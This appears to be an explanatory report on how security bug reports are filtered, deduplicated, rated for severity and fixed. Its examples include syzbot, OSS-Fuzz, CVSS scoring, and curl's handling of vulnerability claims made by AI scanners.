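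In tests by Deshapriya and colleagues, simpler classifiers trained on labelled warnings often did better than language models. Many of those warnings concerned style, such as missing comments, so the result may not apply to security bugs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that some earlier classifiers benefited from data leakage, where information about the test cases gets into the training data.

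The last row of the table describes EVIDENT, a system by Li and colleagues. The model writes a small program containing the suspicious code and its surroundings, and a precise analyzer, rather than the model, decides whether the error can occur there. EVIDENT discards a warning only if the analyzer rules the error out. It also checks that the model hasn't left out inputs that could trigger the bug.

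One of the 40 real bugs was in a driver that used a number to limit how much it wrote to a 16-element array. The driver rejected numbers above 16, but a very large negative number passed the check and became 17 when the program converted it to a smaller number type. An earlier AI filter and a human reviewer had both dismissed the warning.

EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 leaves 98 of the 200 warnings for people to read. It discarded none of the 40 real bugs, but that sample is small enough that a true miss rate of up to about 7% is plausible. Its rule of keeping any warning it cannot settle is easy to copy. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a simpler filter that keeps a whole batch of warnings if the model fails to respond or returns an unreadable answer. Some AI scanners now check their own findings in a similar way before a maintainer sees them.

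## Finding duplicate reports

Even when every report is true, several may describe the same bug. Deduplication means grouping those reports together. If the team splits one bug across several groups, people repeat each other's work. If it merges two bugs into one group, a maintainer may fix one, close the group and leave the other unfixed.

Fuzzers produce many duplicate reports because they try so many inputs that they reach the same bug by different routes. The crashes often look unrelated. For example, a function may corrupt memory with no visible effect, and the program then crashes in whichever function uses that memory next. According to the documentation of syzbot, Google's service for continuously fuzzing the Linux kernel, a single kernel bug sometimes shows up in more than 50 ways.

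### Comparing call stacks

When a program crashes, the computer can produce a call stack, which lists the functions that were running, starting with the one that crashed, then the function that called it, and so on. Stack hashing turns the top few functions on the list into a short code and groups crashes that have the same code. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, describes stack hashing as one of the oldest and most widely used ways to group crashes.

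An invented music player shows how this can go wrong. The example follows the pattern of one by Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*. The functions show_title and show_artist each have a bug, because neither marks where a long text ends. Both pass the text to draw_label, which passes it to draw_text, which reads past the end and crashes. A fuzzer finds three crashes:

| Input | Call stack, starting from the crash |
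|---|---|
| Song with a long title | draw_text, draw_label, show_title, open_song |
| Playlist with a long title | draw_text, draw_label, show_title, open_playlist |
| Song with a long artist name | draw_text, draw_label, show_artist, open_song |

If the tool compares only the top two functions, all three crashes match, so it merges the two bugs. A programmer who fixes show_title may then think the work is done. If the tool compares three functions, it groups the crashes correctly. If it compares four, it splits the title bug in two, because one crash began in open_song and the other in open_playlist.

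The right number of functions to compare depends on how many calls lie between the mistake and the crash, which nobody knows before investigating. If show_title had already finished when the program crashed, it would not be on the stack, and no number would work. Some tools compare one function and others three. Some compute two codes for each crash, a coarse one from the function names and a finer one that adds line numbers and covers the whole stack. Stack hashing also fails when a bug overwrites the stack, as *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) points out, because the list of functions is then unreliable.

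### Titles, coverage, fixes and wording

A tool can instead group crashes by title, which usually combines the type of error with the function where it occurred, such as "out-of-bounds read in draw_text". That title would merge all three of the music player's crashes. Grouping by title can also split one bug into several groups, because the same faulty read gets a different title depending on what is in the memory it reaches.

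In February 2021, after many complaints about duplicates, syzbot's developers made it merge some crashes with different titles. Their announcement, *syzbot reporting less duplicates*, gives the example of two bad reads in the function skb_segment, one from memory the kernel had already released and one from outside a block of memory. syzbot now treats most kinds of bad memory access in the same function as one bug. The developers based the new rules on the duplicates among all the bugs syzbot had reported until then.

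AFL, a popular fuzzer, counts a crash as new if the program took a step between two pieces of code that it had not taken in any earlier crash, or skipped a step that it had taken in all of them. Different bugs probably involve different steps, but so do many inputs that trigger the same bug. In the music player, a crash on a song with a cover picture could count as new even if the picture had nothing to do with the bug.

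After fixing a bug, a team can rerun all the crashing inputs on the repaired program. Inputs that no longer cause a crash probably triggered that bug. Fixing show_title, for example, stops both title crashes but not the artist crash. This method is more reliable than comparing stacks, but someone has to investigate a crash and fix the bug first.

The result also depends on which fix the team chooses. A length check in draw_text would stop all three crashes, and people could then disagree about whether the player had one bug or two. Klees and colleagues consider this a subjective question with no easy answer.

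Some reports contain only prose, with no crash to compare. A tool can turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its words or meaning, and flag pairs of reports whose numbers are close. But two reports of the title bug may have few words in common if one describes a crash in draw_text and the other a missing end marker in show_title. Reports of two different bugs, such as the title bug and the artist bug, might differ only in a function name.

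It is safer to use similar wording as a hint and let a maintainer decide whether two reports describe the same bug. A language model can also read the code and judge whether one change would fix both problems, but if it wrongly calls a report a duplicate, the team may miss a real bug. When the new report includes a working reproducer, the maintainer can check the match by running the reproducer on code that contains the fix for the earlier bug.

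### How far crash counts exceed bug counts

Klees and colleagues measured these errors on cxxfilt, a small program that decodes function names in compiled C++ code. They ran AFL and its variant AFLFast on an old version and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that were distinct under AFL's coverage rule. They then ran every input on 812 versions of the program to find which change stopped each crash.

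As a precaution, they added checks for hidden memory errors, so that a bug still counted if it was present but no longer crashed the program. They also read every change that stopped a crash, and split one of them into five separate fixes. Nine fixes accounted for nearly all of the crashes.

| Grouping method | Groups | Groups per bug |
|---|---|---|
| AFL's coverage rule | 57,044 | about 6,300 |
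| Stack hash of the top three functions | 595 | 66 |
| Fix that stops the crash | 9 | 1 |

The coverage figure is higher than one team would see, because AFL applied its rule separately in each 24-hour run and the table adds the runs together. Within a single run, one bug might still account for about 500 crashes under the coverage rule and 46 stack hashes, so a team that treated each group as a bug would count far too many bugs.

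Stack hashing gave some different bugs the same hash and also split single bugs across several hashes. About 16% of the hashes matched crashes from more than one bug. One bug caused only two crashes, and both had hashes that other bugs shared, so a team that kept one crash per hash could have discarded all evidence of it. Another bug caused 31,103 crashes with 362 different hashes. These figures all come from one program, and results may differ for others.

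Miscounting can also mislead people who are choosing a fuzzer. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL but only slightly more bugs per run, and the difference in bugs was not statistically significant.

### Windows Error Reporting

Microsoft has grouped crashes on a much larger scale since 1999. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the company's Windows Error Reporting service, which by then ran on about a billion computers and had collected billions of reports.

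When a program crashes, the user's computer makes a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed and the position of the failing instruction. If the user agrees, the computer sends the label to Microsoft, which puts reports with the same label into one "bucket". For more than 90% of reports, Microsoft already has enough data about the bucket, so the server only adds one to a count and nobody has to read the report.

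For the rest, the server can ask for a snapshot of the program's memory. Software then applies about 500 rules to work out which function was probably at fault. It gives the lowest priority to basic functions that are never the cause, such as those that copy memory, and a low priority to the core of the operating system. In the music player, rules that skipped draw_text and draw_label would point to show_title and show_artist, which gives the right two groups. Microsoft's programmers had to work out such rules from experience and were adding about one a week.

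The service still split reports of many bugs across several buckets. In a test version of Office 2010, this put up to 18% of Outlook reports and up to 37% of PowerPoint reports in the wrong bucket. The true shares are probably lower, because the estimate counts every bucket with only one report as a mistake.

Glerum and colleagues found wrong merges much less common. They also expected these mistakes to correct themselves, because once programmers fix one bug in a bucket, reports of the other keep arriving and become easy to notice. But this depends on a constant supply of new reports. If a maintainer wrongly closes a written report as a duplicate, the person who found the flaw may not report it again.

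Microsoft's programmers also use the counts to decide what to fix first. In each of four Office programs, fewer than 1% of the buckets accounted for a quarter of the reports. A large bucket usually means that a bug affects many users, but a single computer infected with malware sent 27,000 reports.

### When syzbot treats a crash as new

While a bug is open, syzbot adds every similar-looking crash to it. A developer who fixes the bug tells syzbot which change contains the fix, but the bug stays open until that change has reached every build on every kernel branch syzbot tests. After that, syzbot reports a similar crash as a new bug.

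Without this rule, syzbot would keep reporting bugs that developers had just fixed, because the same crash would still occur on branches that didn't have the fix yet. The rule also helps expose fixes that don't work, because syzbot files a new report if the crash recurs after the old bug has closed.

However, the rule can hide a different bug that causes a similar crash. Suppose syzbot were testing the music player and someone had fixed show_title. Syzbot would still file crashes caused by show_artist under the old bug until every branch had the fix, and developers would have little reason to look at them.

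In *Can we specify repro to use for "#syz test" request?* (Handa and Nogikh, 2025), Handa found the wait too long and wanted syzbot to open a new bug whenever a crash occurred on a branch that already had the fix. Nogikh thought this sounded reasonable but worried about how it would fit with the rest of the system. Developers can withdraw a fix until it has reached every branch, so syzbot might end up with two open records for one bug.

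Developers can also correct syzbot's groups by emailing commands that mark one bug as a duplicate of another or separate them again. Automatic tests can also fail to distinguish bugs. LPC's *Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing* (2023), a set of conference slides, notes that one reproducer may trigger several unrelated bugs.

### Duplicates found with language models

When people run similar AI tools on the same code, they find the same flaws and describe them in different words. Suppose 20 researchers each independently have a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw. If a given researcher finds it, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the other 19 will too. With five researchers, the chance is 34%. Similar models probably detect similar flaws, which would make duplicates even more likely.

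By April 2026, the Linux kernel's private security list was receiving duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before, according to Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles these reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). The list had received two or three reports a week in about 2024, but had been getting five to ten a day since the start of 2026. Most of the newer reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

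Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, also reported that several independent groups using language models had found the same flaws while those flaws were still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior kernel developer, wrote that duplicates were arriving within the few days it took to merge a fix.

In *Documentation*, a mailing-list discussion of the kernel's reporting rules, Tarreau (2026) counted about one duplicate a day during one week around the start of May, and some bugs had two. If the list was still receiving five to ten reports a day, 10% to 20% were duplicates.

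In a 17 May message quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, Torvalds, who leads kernel development, complained of "enormous duplication" and called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". He said people were spending all their time forwarding reports or telling reporters that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier. He added that a private list makes duplication worse because reporters can't see what others have sent. He advised people who find a bug with AI to assume that somebody else has found it too, and to contribute a patch.

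*VEGA* (Tan, 2026) presented a tool that had found hundreds of valid kernel bugs since February. To avoid flooding the mailing lists, Tan's team first fixed as many as it could. In July it proposed a reporting process modelled on syzbot's. If such a process included a public record, other researchers could check the record for a bug before reporting it.

Duplicates have risen sharply in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted two duplicates on 8 September 2026 and about 1,660 on 2 November, or 4.4% of the 37,966 findings. VulnCheck, a security company, thinks the number rose because findings wait so long that other people find and fix the bugs first.

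That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so part of the jump may reflect when the company recorded the duplicates. VulnCheck's figures also don't show how many of the duplicates were flaws outsiders had found and how many were flaws Anthropic's own scans had found twice.

### Whether a flaw that many people find is still secret

In early May, Torvalds argued that a bug found with ordinary AI tools is by definition not secret. Later that month, the Linux kernel added a rule that reporters must treat AI-found bugs as public. An older version of the kernel's rules let people report a bug to a public list if anyone could find it with a widely available scanner, and the new rule extended that exception.

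If several honest researchers find a flaw within days, an attacker with similar tools may also have found it during the embargo. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, concluded that projects should refuse embargoes for such flaws because they cannot know who else has run the same tool and kept quiet.

Tarreau (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that embargoes now harm security because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. Tarreau thinks attackers don't need the best models, since they can run a small one several times and help it investigate further. Tarreau now merges and releases fixes without waiting, and leaves unnecessary details out of the public description.

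Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that a bug people could find is different from a bug they know about. Anyone could always look for bugs in open-source code, but they had to look in the right place. After a public report, many more people know where to look, possibly before there is a patch. Peisach asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program has only a finite number of bugs.

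Tarreau replied that finding the right place had become easy. A model running on Tarreau's own computer had searched the kernel's networking code for one class of bug and found a recently published bug without being given any hint about it. This is a single case, and Tarreau had chosen the class of bug. Tarreau also argued that keeping reproducers private would slow down unskilled attackers, who do the most damage, and that skilled criminals were probably already using such flaws. As for making the rule temporary, the kernel's developers regularly update their rules as circumstances change.

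Kroah-Hartman also claimed that AI companies feed their models' output back into later versions, which would make every finding public. He offered no evidence for this in the discussion, but the case against embargoes doesn't depend on the claim.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), the company ROI AI disputed that duplicates were so common. It had reported a dozen issues to OpenStack, a cloud computing project, and the maintainer in the discussion had not called any of them invalid or duplicate. But this is a small sample, and overloaded maintainers may not answer every report.

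ROI AI also considered duplicates useful for deciding what to fix first. They are less useful for this than the counts in Windows Error Reporting, where a large number means that many users have had the same crash. Several AI-assisted reports of one flaw show that it is easy to find, but not that it would do much harm. But if the flaw is serious, the ease of finding it is a good reason to fix it quickly.

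When several people report the same flaw, their reports are strong evidence that it is no longer secret. Duplicates are weaker evidence about the other 80% to 90% of reports on the kernel list, for which maintainers knew of only one finder. Some of those flaws may have taken an unusually long or expensive search to find, and Peisach's objection is strongest for them. Torvalds limited his argument to "more or less standard AI tools" and excluded efforts on the scale of a government's, but the Linux kernel's written rule covers any bug that someone identified with the help of AI.

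## Judging severity

Once a team knows that a bug is real and new, it has to judge whether an attacker could exploit it, under what conditions, and what harm could result.

The answers can conflict. In June 2026, curl announced a flaw in a feature that saves time on repeat visits to a server. The feature sends the start of a request before curl has finished checking the server's certificate, which proves the server's identity. An attacker impersonating the server could therefore receive confidential data. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-9545* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, this can happen only if the application has turned the feature on, still has details of an earlier connection and uses HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. curl's team rated the flaw low, but an outside scorer gave it 7.5 out of 10 under CVSS, which counts as high.

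### How CVSS produces a score

Under version 3.1 of CVSS, a scorer answers eight questions about a flaw. Four are about the attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something first. Another is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The last three are about the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability. Each answer stands for a fixed number. If the damage doesn't spread, the formula is:

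*score = 6.42 × impact + 8.22 × network access × complexity × privileges × user action*

*impact = 1 − (1 − confidentiality loss) × (1 − integrity loss) × (1 − availability loss)*

Each loss has a value of 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The scorer rounds the result up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

For an attack that works over the network, has low complexity and needs no privileges or user action, the second part of the formula is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. If the attack exposes important data but does no other damage, the impact is 0.56, which adds 3.6 for a total of 7.5.

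Rating the complexity as high replaces 0.77 with 0.44 and lowers the score to 5.9, which is still medium. Complexity has only these two values, so an attack that depends on one unlikely condition can get the same score as one that depends on six. Scorers also have to assume that the software has whatever settings the attack requires. A flaw in an option that almost nobody uses can therefore score as high as the same flaw in an option everybody uses.

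### Why curl uses four levels instead

This is much of Stenberg's complaint in *CVSS is dead to us*, a January 2025 post on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. The formula tends to give network software a high score, and it doesn't account for a guess that a problem affects only a few users or an unusual platform. curl's team makes that guess itself and chooses one of four severity levels, which it defines roughly as follows.

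| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Low | Very hard or unlikely to exploit, for example because it depends on timing or rare options |
| Medium | Easier to exploit, but usually serious only if something else also happens |
| High | Serious in itself, with real-world impact, and not hard to exploit |
| Critical | A remote attacker can easily take over a system that has a common configuration |

Curl may not need all four of its severity levels. In a 2022 discussion, one of its maintainers thought high and critical differed very little in practice, but saw a reason to keep both because the bug bounties of the time used the same four levels.

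When curl publishes a CVE without a CVSS score, somebody else adds one. Curl had rated one flaw low, but in late 2024 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, scored it 9.1, which is critical. Stenberg spent part of a Sunday asking the agency to lower the score to 5.3, and within ninety minutes CISA changed it to 3.4 without explanation. An earlier post, *nvd damage continued* (2023), describes how the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), another US government service, similarly corrected a score from 9.8 to 7.2.

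Scores that far off matter because many companies run scanners that raise an alert for any installed program with a high-scoring CVE. Some companies' contracts require them to deal with every alert within a set number of days. Stenberg has heard of users deleting parts of their operating system to silence an alert. curl's own severity level doesn't help much because, according to a scanner developer who commented on the post, it is missing from the central CVE database, where scanners get their data.

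Other commenters defended CVSS, pointing out that the published number is only a starting point, which each organisation is supposed to adjust for its own systems using further parts of the standard. On this view, the fault lies with scorers who answer carelessly and companies that skip the adjustment. Stenberg replied that no single score can suit every environment.

That objection also applies to curl's four levels. curl has around thirty billion installations, most of them inside other products, and its maintainers can't see what those products do with it. One commenter asked why anyone should trust the maintainers' guesses. Stenberg answered in the post that the team knows the code and how people use it. But in *a CVE dispute*, a post from June 2026, he wrote that the team doesn't know how users use curl and so can't take that into account. Both statements can be true if the maintainers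 know the common uses but not the particular ones. But "low" may be the wrong level for an application that turns on the early-sending feature.

People who know the code can at least tell which combinations of settings are plausible. Outside scorers often have only a short description, and they don't always agree. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 08/19/2026* (2026) compares two scorers' answers. For one flaw, they agreed on six of the eight questions but disagreed about the attack's complexity and whether the damage would spread.

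### Why reports overstate severity

curl's team can usually tell quickly that a claim is less than high, and this was true of over 90% of submissions in recent years, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. He added that it is "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem. If reporters made honest mistakes in both directions, some of them would.

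Money is one reason, since when curl still paid bounties, the amount depended on the severity level. Credit is another, since a researcher can show a published CVE to employers. When Stenberg mentioned a dispute with a reporter on social media, another developer replied that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV". That developer had recently argued with someone who wanted a CVE for a bug in the firmware updater fwupd.

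Reporters also risk more by underrating a bug than by overrating it, because calling a dangerous flaw harmless may make them look incompetent, while exaggerating a harmless bug takes up other people's time. Outside scorers are in a similar position. One commenter on Stenberg's CVSS post suggested scoring an unfamiliar program from its CVE description alone. Anyone who thinks "well, possibly" at each question will end up with the highest score.

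Language models overstate severity too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings in Anthropic's ledger critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives a breakdown for 27 flaws found by Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

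| Rating | Claude Mythos | Maintainers and independent scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Part of this gap may come from how Anthropic chooses what to report. The company prioritizes critical and high-severity findings. If it relies on Claude's ratings to pick them, findings that Claude rated too high are more likely to reach a maintainer than findings it rated too low. The maintainers' ratings would then be lower than Claude's on average, even if Claude erred equally often in both directions.

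But Stenberg also sees a cause other than selection. Models try strange sequences of calls and combinations of options until something unexpected happens, then treat the result as a vulnerability. Often no real application would use the combination, or the fault would appear every time and the application's developers would notice it at once. A model that has only the source code can't easily tell that no application uses the code that way.

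### A hostname that begins with a dot

One such bug led to curl's first formal dispute over a CVE. When curl connects to a secure website, it checks that the name in the address matches the name on the server's certificate. A certificate for *.example.com covers names such as www.example.com. It should not cover ".example.com", with nothing before the dot, but because of a mistake, curl's matching function accepted it.

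An attacker would have had great difficulty exploiting this mistake. The internet's naming system doesn't allow names that begin with a dot, so somebody would have had to enter the name and its address on the victim's computer. The application would then have had to connect to that name, and the attacker would have had to run an impostor server with a suitable certificate. The mistake also affected only some builds of curl. The team fixed it but considered it "lower than low" and refused to give it a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes.

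| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early December 2025 | curl receives the report and assesses it |
| 8 December 2025 | The team fixes the bug and adds tests, then debates whether it deserves a CVE |
| 10 February 2026 | MITRE informs curl of the dispute, and Stenberg explains the refusal |
| 28 May 2026 | MITRE asks for the reasons, and Stenberg sends nearly the same reply |
| 15 June 2026 | MITRE asks again, and Stenberg replies again |
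| 24 June 2026 | MITRE agrees with curl and closes the case |

The maintainers had to assess the report, write a fix, write tests, debate the CVE and answer MITRE three times. The first three tasks improved curl, but the debate and the replies to MITRE only settled whether the bug should have a CVE number, and the last reply came more than six months after the fix. Each reply took little work, since Stenberg mostly repeated himself and linked to the public discussion, but somebody had to keep track of the case the whole time.

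Giving in would have taken the team less effort but passed the work on to others. Every curl CVE sets off checks and updates around the world. If one installation in a million led somebody to spend ten minutes on a CVE, thirty billion installations would add up to 5,000 hours of work.

curl did assign a CVE to one flaw involving dots, which it fixed in June 2026. A server whose name ended with a dot could set a cookie for a whole group of unrelated websites, such as all those ending in "co.uk." with the final dot. Names that end with a dot are legitimate and work on the ordinary internet, so an attacker needs far less help.

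### The 45 findings of November 2026

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, which tested the same boundary on a larger scale. Anthropic had rated one medium and the other 44 low. Stenberg published the team's verdicts on 18 November.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
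| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The five included the one Anthropic had rated medium. The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards. A maintainer who accepted its proposed patch on trust would have replaced correct code in curl with code that had the vulnerability the report warned about.

About 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in the year had described ordinary bugs. The scanner was better than those reports at finding real problems but worse at telling which ones were vulnerabilities. It did distinguish between the two to some extent, since the same email listed another 23 problems as ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analysed. Anthropic had rated nearly all the claimed vulnerabilities as low severity, so it and the curl team disagreed mainly about whether a minor problem should count as a vulnerability.

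VulnCheck had published an earlier count on 9 November, when 34 reports were public. By then, curl had judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. The other 11 of the 45 claims had not yet appeared because Stenberg was filing them over several days. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities later fell from six to five, even though the team still had 20 claims to judge. If both counts cover the same reports, the team must have changed its mind about at least one of the six. A small counting difference is also possible, because KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) traced the earlier figures to a LinkedIn post by Stenberg that KIberblick could not view.

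Such reversals are part of curl's procedure. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that a maintainer first labels each public report as awaiting assessment and later changes the label to none, low or medium. Anyone can comment, and the team will reconsider a verdict if someone objects convincingly.

Anthropic reports a 94.2% true positive rate for its findings, counting a real bug as a true positive even if the maintainer considers it outside the project's threat model. VulnCheck argued that curl's rejections cast doubt on that rate. Of the 45 curl findings, 41 (91%) were true positives by Anthropic's standard, and 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's. Neither figure can confirm or refute the 94.2%, because that rate comes from findings that outside security firms had checked, and the scanner's reports to curl had no such check.

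Other AI-assisted reviews of curl have produced few accepted vulnerabilities. In May, a report made with Claude Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reported that three were behaviour already described in curl's documentation, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, sent 22 issues of varying severity. The curl team had accepted one of them when Stenberg wrote about them that week.

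The security company Aisle has been far more successful. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that its AI tools and staff found 35 curl flaws that received CVEs over about a year, more than any other group or person. Stenberg praised the skilled people who backed up its findings, which suggests that human checking before submission helped. He didn't say how many of Aisle's claims the curl team rejected, so its confirmed rate could be lower than the CVE count suggests.

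### A serious flaw from the same scanner

Two months before the batch of 45, the same scanner had found a flaw in curl that, under the right conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of somebody uploading data to it. Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, reported the flaw on 15 September 2026. The security team confirmed it within hours and rated its severity high, a level the team had given to only two other flaws since 2021. The team also brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October.

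In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg explained why the team didn't call the flaw critical. The victim has to upload data to the attacker's server, and the attack depends on the size of the upload and on details of the victim's system that vary widely. The team thought it extremely difficult to meet all these conditions in practice. An attempted attack would most likely just crash the program.

This reasoning doesn't follow curl's written definitions, under which a high-severity flaw is "not hard" to exploit and one that is very hard to exploit is rated low. The team evidently let the possible harm outweigh the difficulty, as most people probably would. An outsider therefore couldn't have worked out the rating from the definitions. With CVSS, an outsider can at least see which answers led to the score and dispute one of them.

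The flaw also shows that a source's confirmed rate is a limited measure of its value. If a team ignored a scanner because only 11% of its claims were vulnerabilities, it would save many hours on trivial reports but could miss the one that justified an early release. If Anthropic's ratings were reliable, a team could start with the claims rated high and leave those rated low for later.

### Whether curl is right to raise the bar

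One reason so few of the 45 findings counted as vulnerabilities is that curl had made the test stricter. Stenberg wrote in October that he personally aimed to decline more reports of problems that don't hurt any users or existing applications. By November, the team was gradually raising the requirements for a low rating and treating more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs.

There are good reasons besides the maintainers' workload to refuse a CVE for a problem that will never occur. Such a CVE makes people around the world check and update for no benefit. The old threshold also dates from a time when most reports came from people, who were less likely to try thousands of odd combinations of options. Curl still fixes the bugs when it refuses a CVE, but the team doesn't have to write an advisory or trace the affected versions.

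Stenberg also wrote in the October post that the team had neither the time nor the will to handle reports at this pace, and that "something needs to give way". curl was already refusing CVEs for "lower than low" problems before it tightened its standard, as the leading-dot case shows. But the flood of reports appears to be why the team became stricter when it did.

The change can leave some Linux users exposed for longer when curl's team misjudges a bug. Many distributions keep an old version of a program and copy in only the important fixes, which they often identify by CVE, so they may leave out a fix that has none. The change also makes curl's statistics harder to compare over time, because the confirmed rate can fall even if the reports are just as good.

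The team could measure how far its standard has moved by re-rating a sample of its older low-severity flaws without seeing the original verdicts, then counting the share that no longer qualify. It could also check whether the standard loosens when fewer reports arrive, since a standard that is stricter simply because of better judgement should stay strict. For now, the stated reasons are sound enough to justify the change even in a year with few reports, but the team has an incentive to keep raising the standard because each increase saves it work. The public labels let outsiders object, provided somebody reads the rejected reports.

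### How many flaws get a CVE, and how many attackers use

The Linux kernel's developers also can't be sure how people use their software, but they assign CVEs freely and don't give even a rough severity level. SOCRadar's *Month report* (2024) counted 274 new Linux CVEs in November 2024, more than for any other vendor and about 7% of the 4,054 published that month. An administrator who spent five minutes on each Linux CVE would have needed about 23 hours that month. Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl for 2026 up to mid-November, already a very large number for the project.

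The kernel's practice makes users less likely to miss a fix that matters to them, but each user has to work out which CVEs matter. curl's team makes that judgement for all its users and will sometimes be wrong for some of them. The kernel's approach suits large organisations that can filter CVEs by the parts of the kernel they use, or that install every update. It is much harder for a small company whose contract requires it to answer every alert.

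Total numbers have grown quickly. Stenberg put the figure for 2024 at over 40,000 CVEs, and VulnCheck counted 93,450 in 2026 by 9 November.

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws. Of the 4,054 CVEs published in November 2024, 1,871 were rated high or critical, but only 22, or about 0.5% of the total, were on CISA's list of flaws known to be under attack. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a flaw will be attacked. This is partly because CVSS measures how bad an attack could be, while attackers also care about how many targets they can reach and what they can gain.

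Some of the additional CVEs may still be dangerous. If attackers exploited about 0.5% of each year's CVEs, they would be using about 500 of the flaws published in 2026 by early November, compared with a little over 200 from all of 2024.

VulnCheck credits 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited, or 0.45%. That is close to the share for November 2024, although VulnCheck uses its own list of exploited flaws rather than CISA's. VulnCheck takes the small number as a sign that the findings are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. But many of the flaws are recent, so attackers have had little time to use them, and some exploitation goes unnoticed. The rate would also be low if maintainers had fixed dangerous flaws before attackers found them.

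## Fixing or leaving what fuzzers find: OSS-Fuzz and syzbot

A team that accepts a bug as real still has to decide whether to fix it. Two of Google's fuzzing services have detailed public records of these decisions. OSS-Fuzz tests many separate open-source projects, whose developers fix most of the bugs within three months. syzbot tests the Linux kernel and has had a long list of open bugs for years.

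### How OSS-Fuzz handles a bug

Once a project's developers supply build instructions and fuzz targets, OSS-Fuzz keeps testing the latest code and files a report on each new crash. At first, only project members can read the report.

OSS-Fuzz report 20000 concerned an integer overflow in binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. OSS-Fuzz traced the fault to changes from 17 to 19 December 2019 and filed the report on 10 January 2020. A day later, it reran the failing input and found that the fault was gone. It made the report public on 10 February.

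OSS-Fuzz publishes a report 30 days after the bug is fixed or 90 days after it is discovered, whichever comes first. The delay gives maintainers time to distribute a fix, and the deadline gives them a reason to write one, since attackers can read published reports. But nothing forces a project to meet the deadline, and OSS-Fuzz publishes the report after 90 days even if the bug remains unfixed.

OSS-Fuzz grew from about 300 projects in 2020 to more than 1,250 in 2024, according to *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024). GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* later put the number at more than 1,300.

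### How quickly projects fix OSS-Fuzz bugs

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) covers 23,907 bug reports about 316 projects, dating from May 2016 to October 2020. Developers had fixed 18,759 of the bugs, half of them within 5.3 days and 90% within 90 days. The other 5,148, or 22%, had been open for a median of 437 days. Developers therefore fixed 71% of all the bugs within 90 days.

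Severity explains only some of the variation in fix times. Developers took a median of 2.8 days to fix writes past the end of a buffer, which can let an attacker run code, and 10 days to fix timeouts. But they fixed memory leaks, which are much less dangerous, in 2.3 days, perhaps because leaks are easier to fix.

In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) found a median of only 2 days between detection and fix. They started with 44,102 reports and had to match each one to the change that fixed the bug. They dropped 13,155 reports that described failed builds or gave no details of a fix, and many more that they could not match to a single change, which left 10,061.

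Those 10,061 bugs had all been fixed, so the 2 days don't account for bugs that developers left unfixed. Keller and colleagues also measured the time until a developer wrote the fix, while Ding and Le Goues measured it until OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix.

The bugs had usually been in the code for much longer. The median time from the change that introduced a bug to its fix was 324 days, most of it before OSS-Fuzz detected anything. Of the bugs whose origin Keller and colleagues could trace, 47% were older than their project's first OSS-Fuzz report.

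A project that joins OSS-Fuzz can expect a batch of old bugs at the start. The rate of new reports fell over time in 95% of projects. Excluding the old bugs, it fell in only 52%, so the work may never run out.

### Flaky crashes, timeouts and memory limits

Some crashes do not recur reliably when OSS-Fuzz reruns the same input. OSS-Fuzz ignores most of these "flaky" crashes but reports the ones it sees very often. Flaky bugs made up 13% of the reports in Ding and Le Goues's data. Developers had left 86% of them unfixed, compared with 12% of the others, so flaky bugs accounted for just over half of all unfixed bugs.

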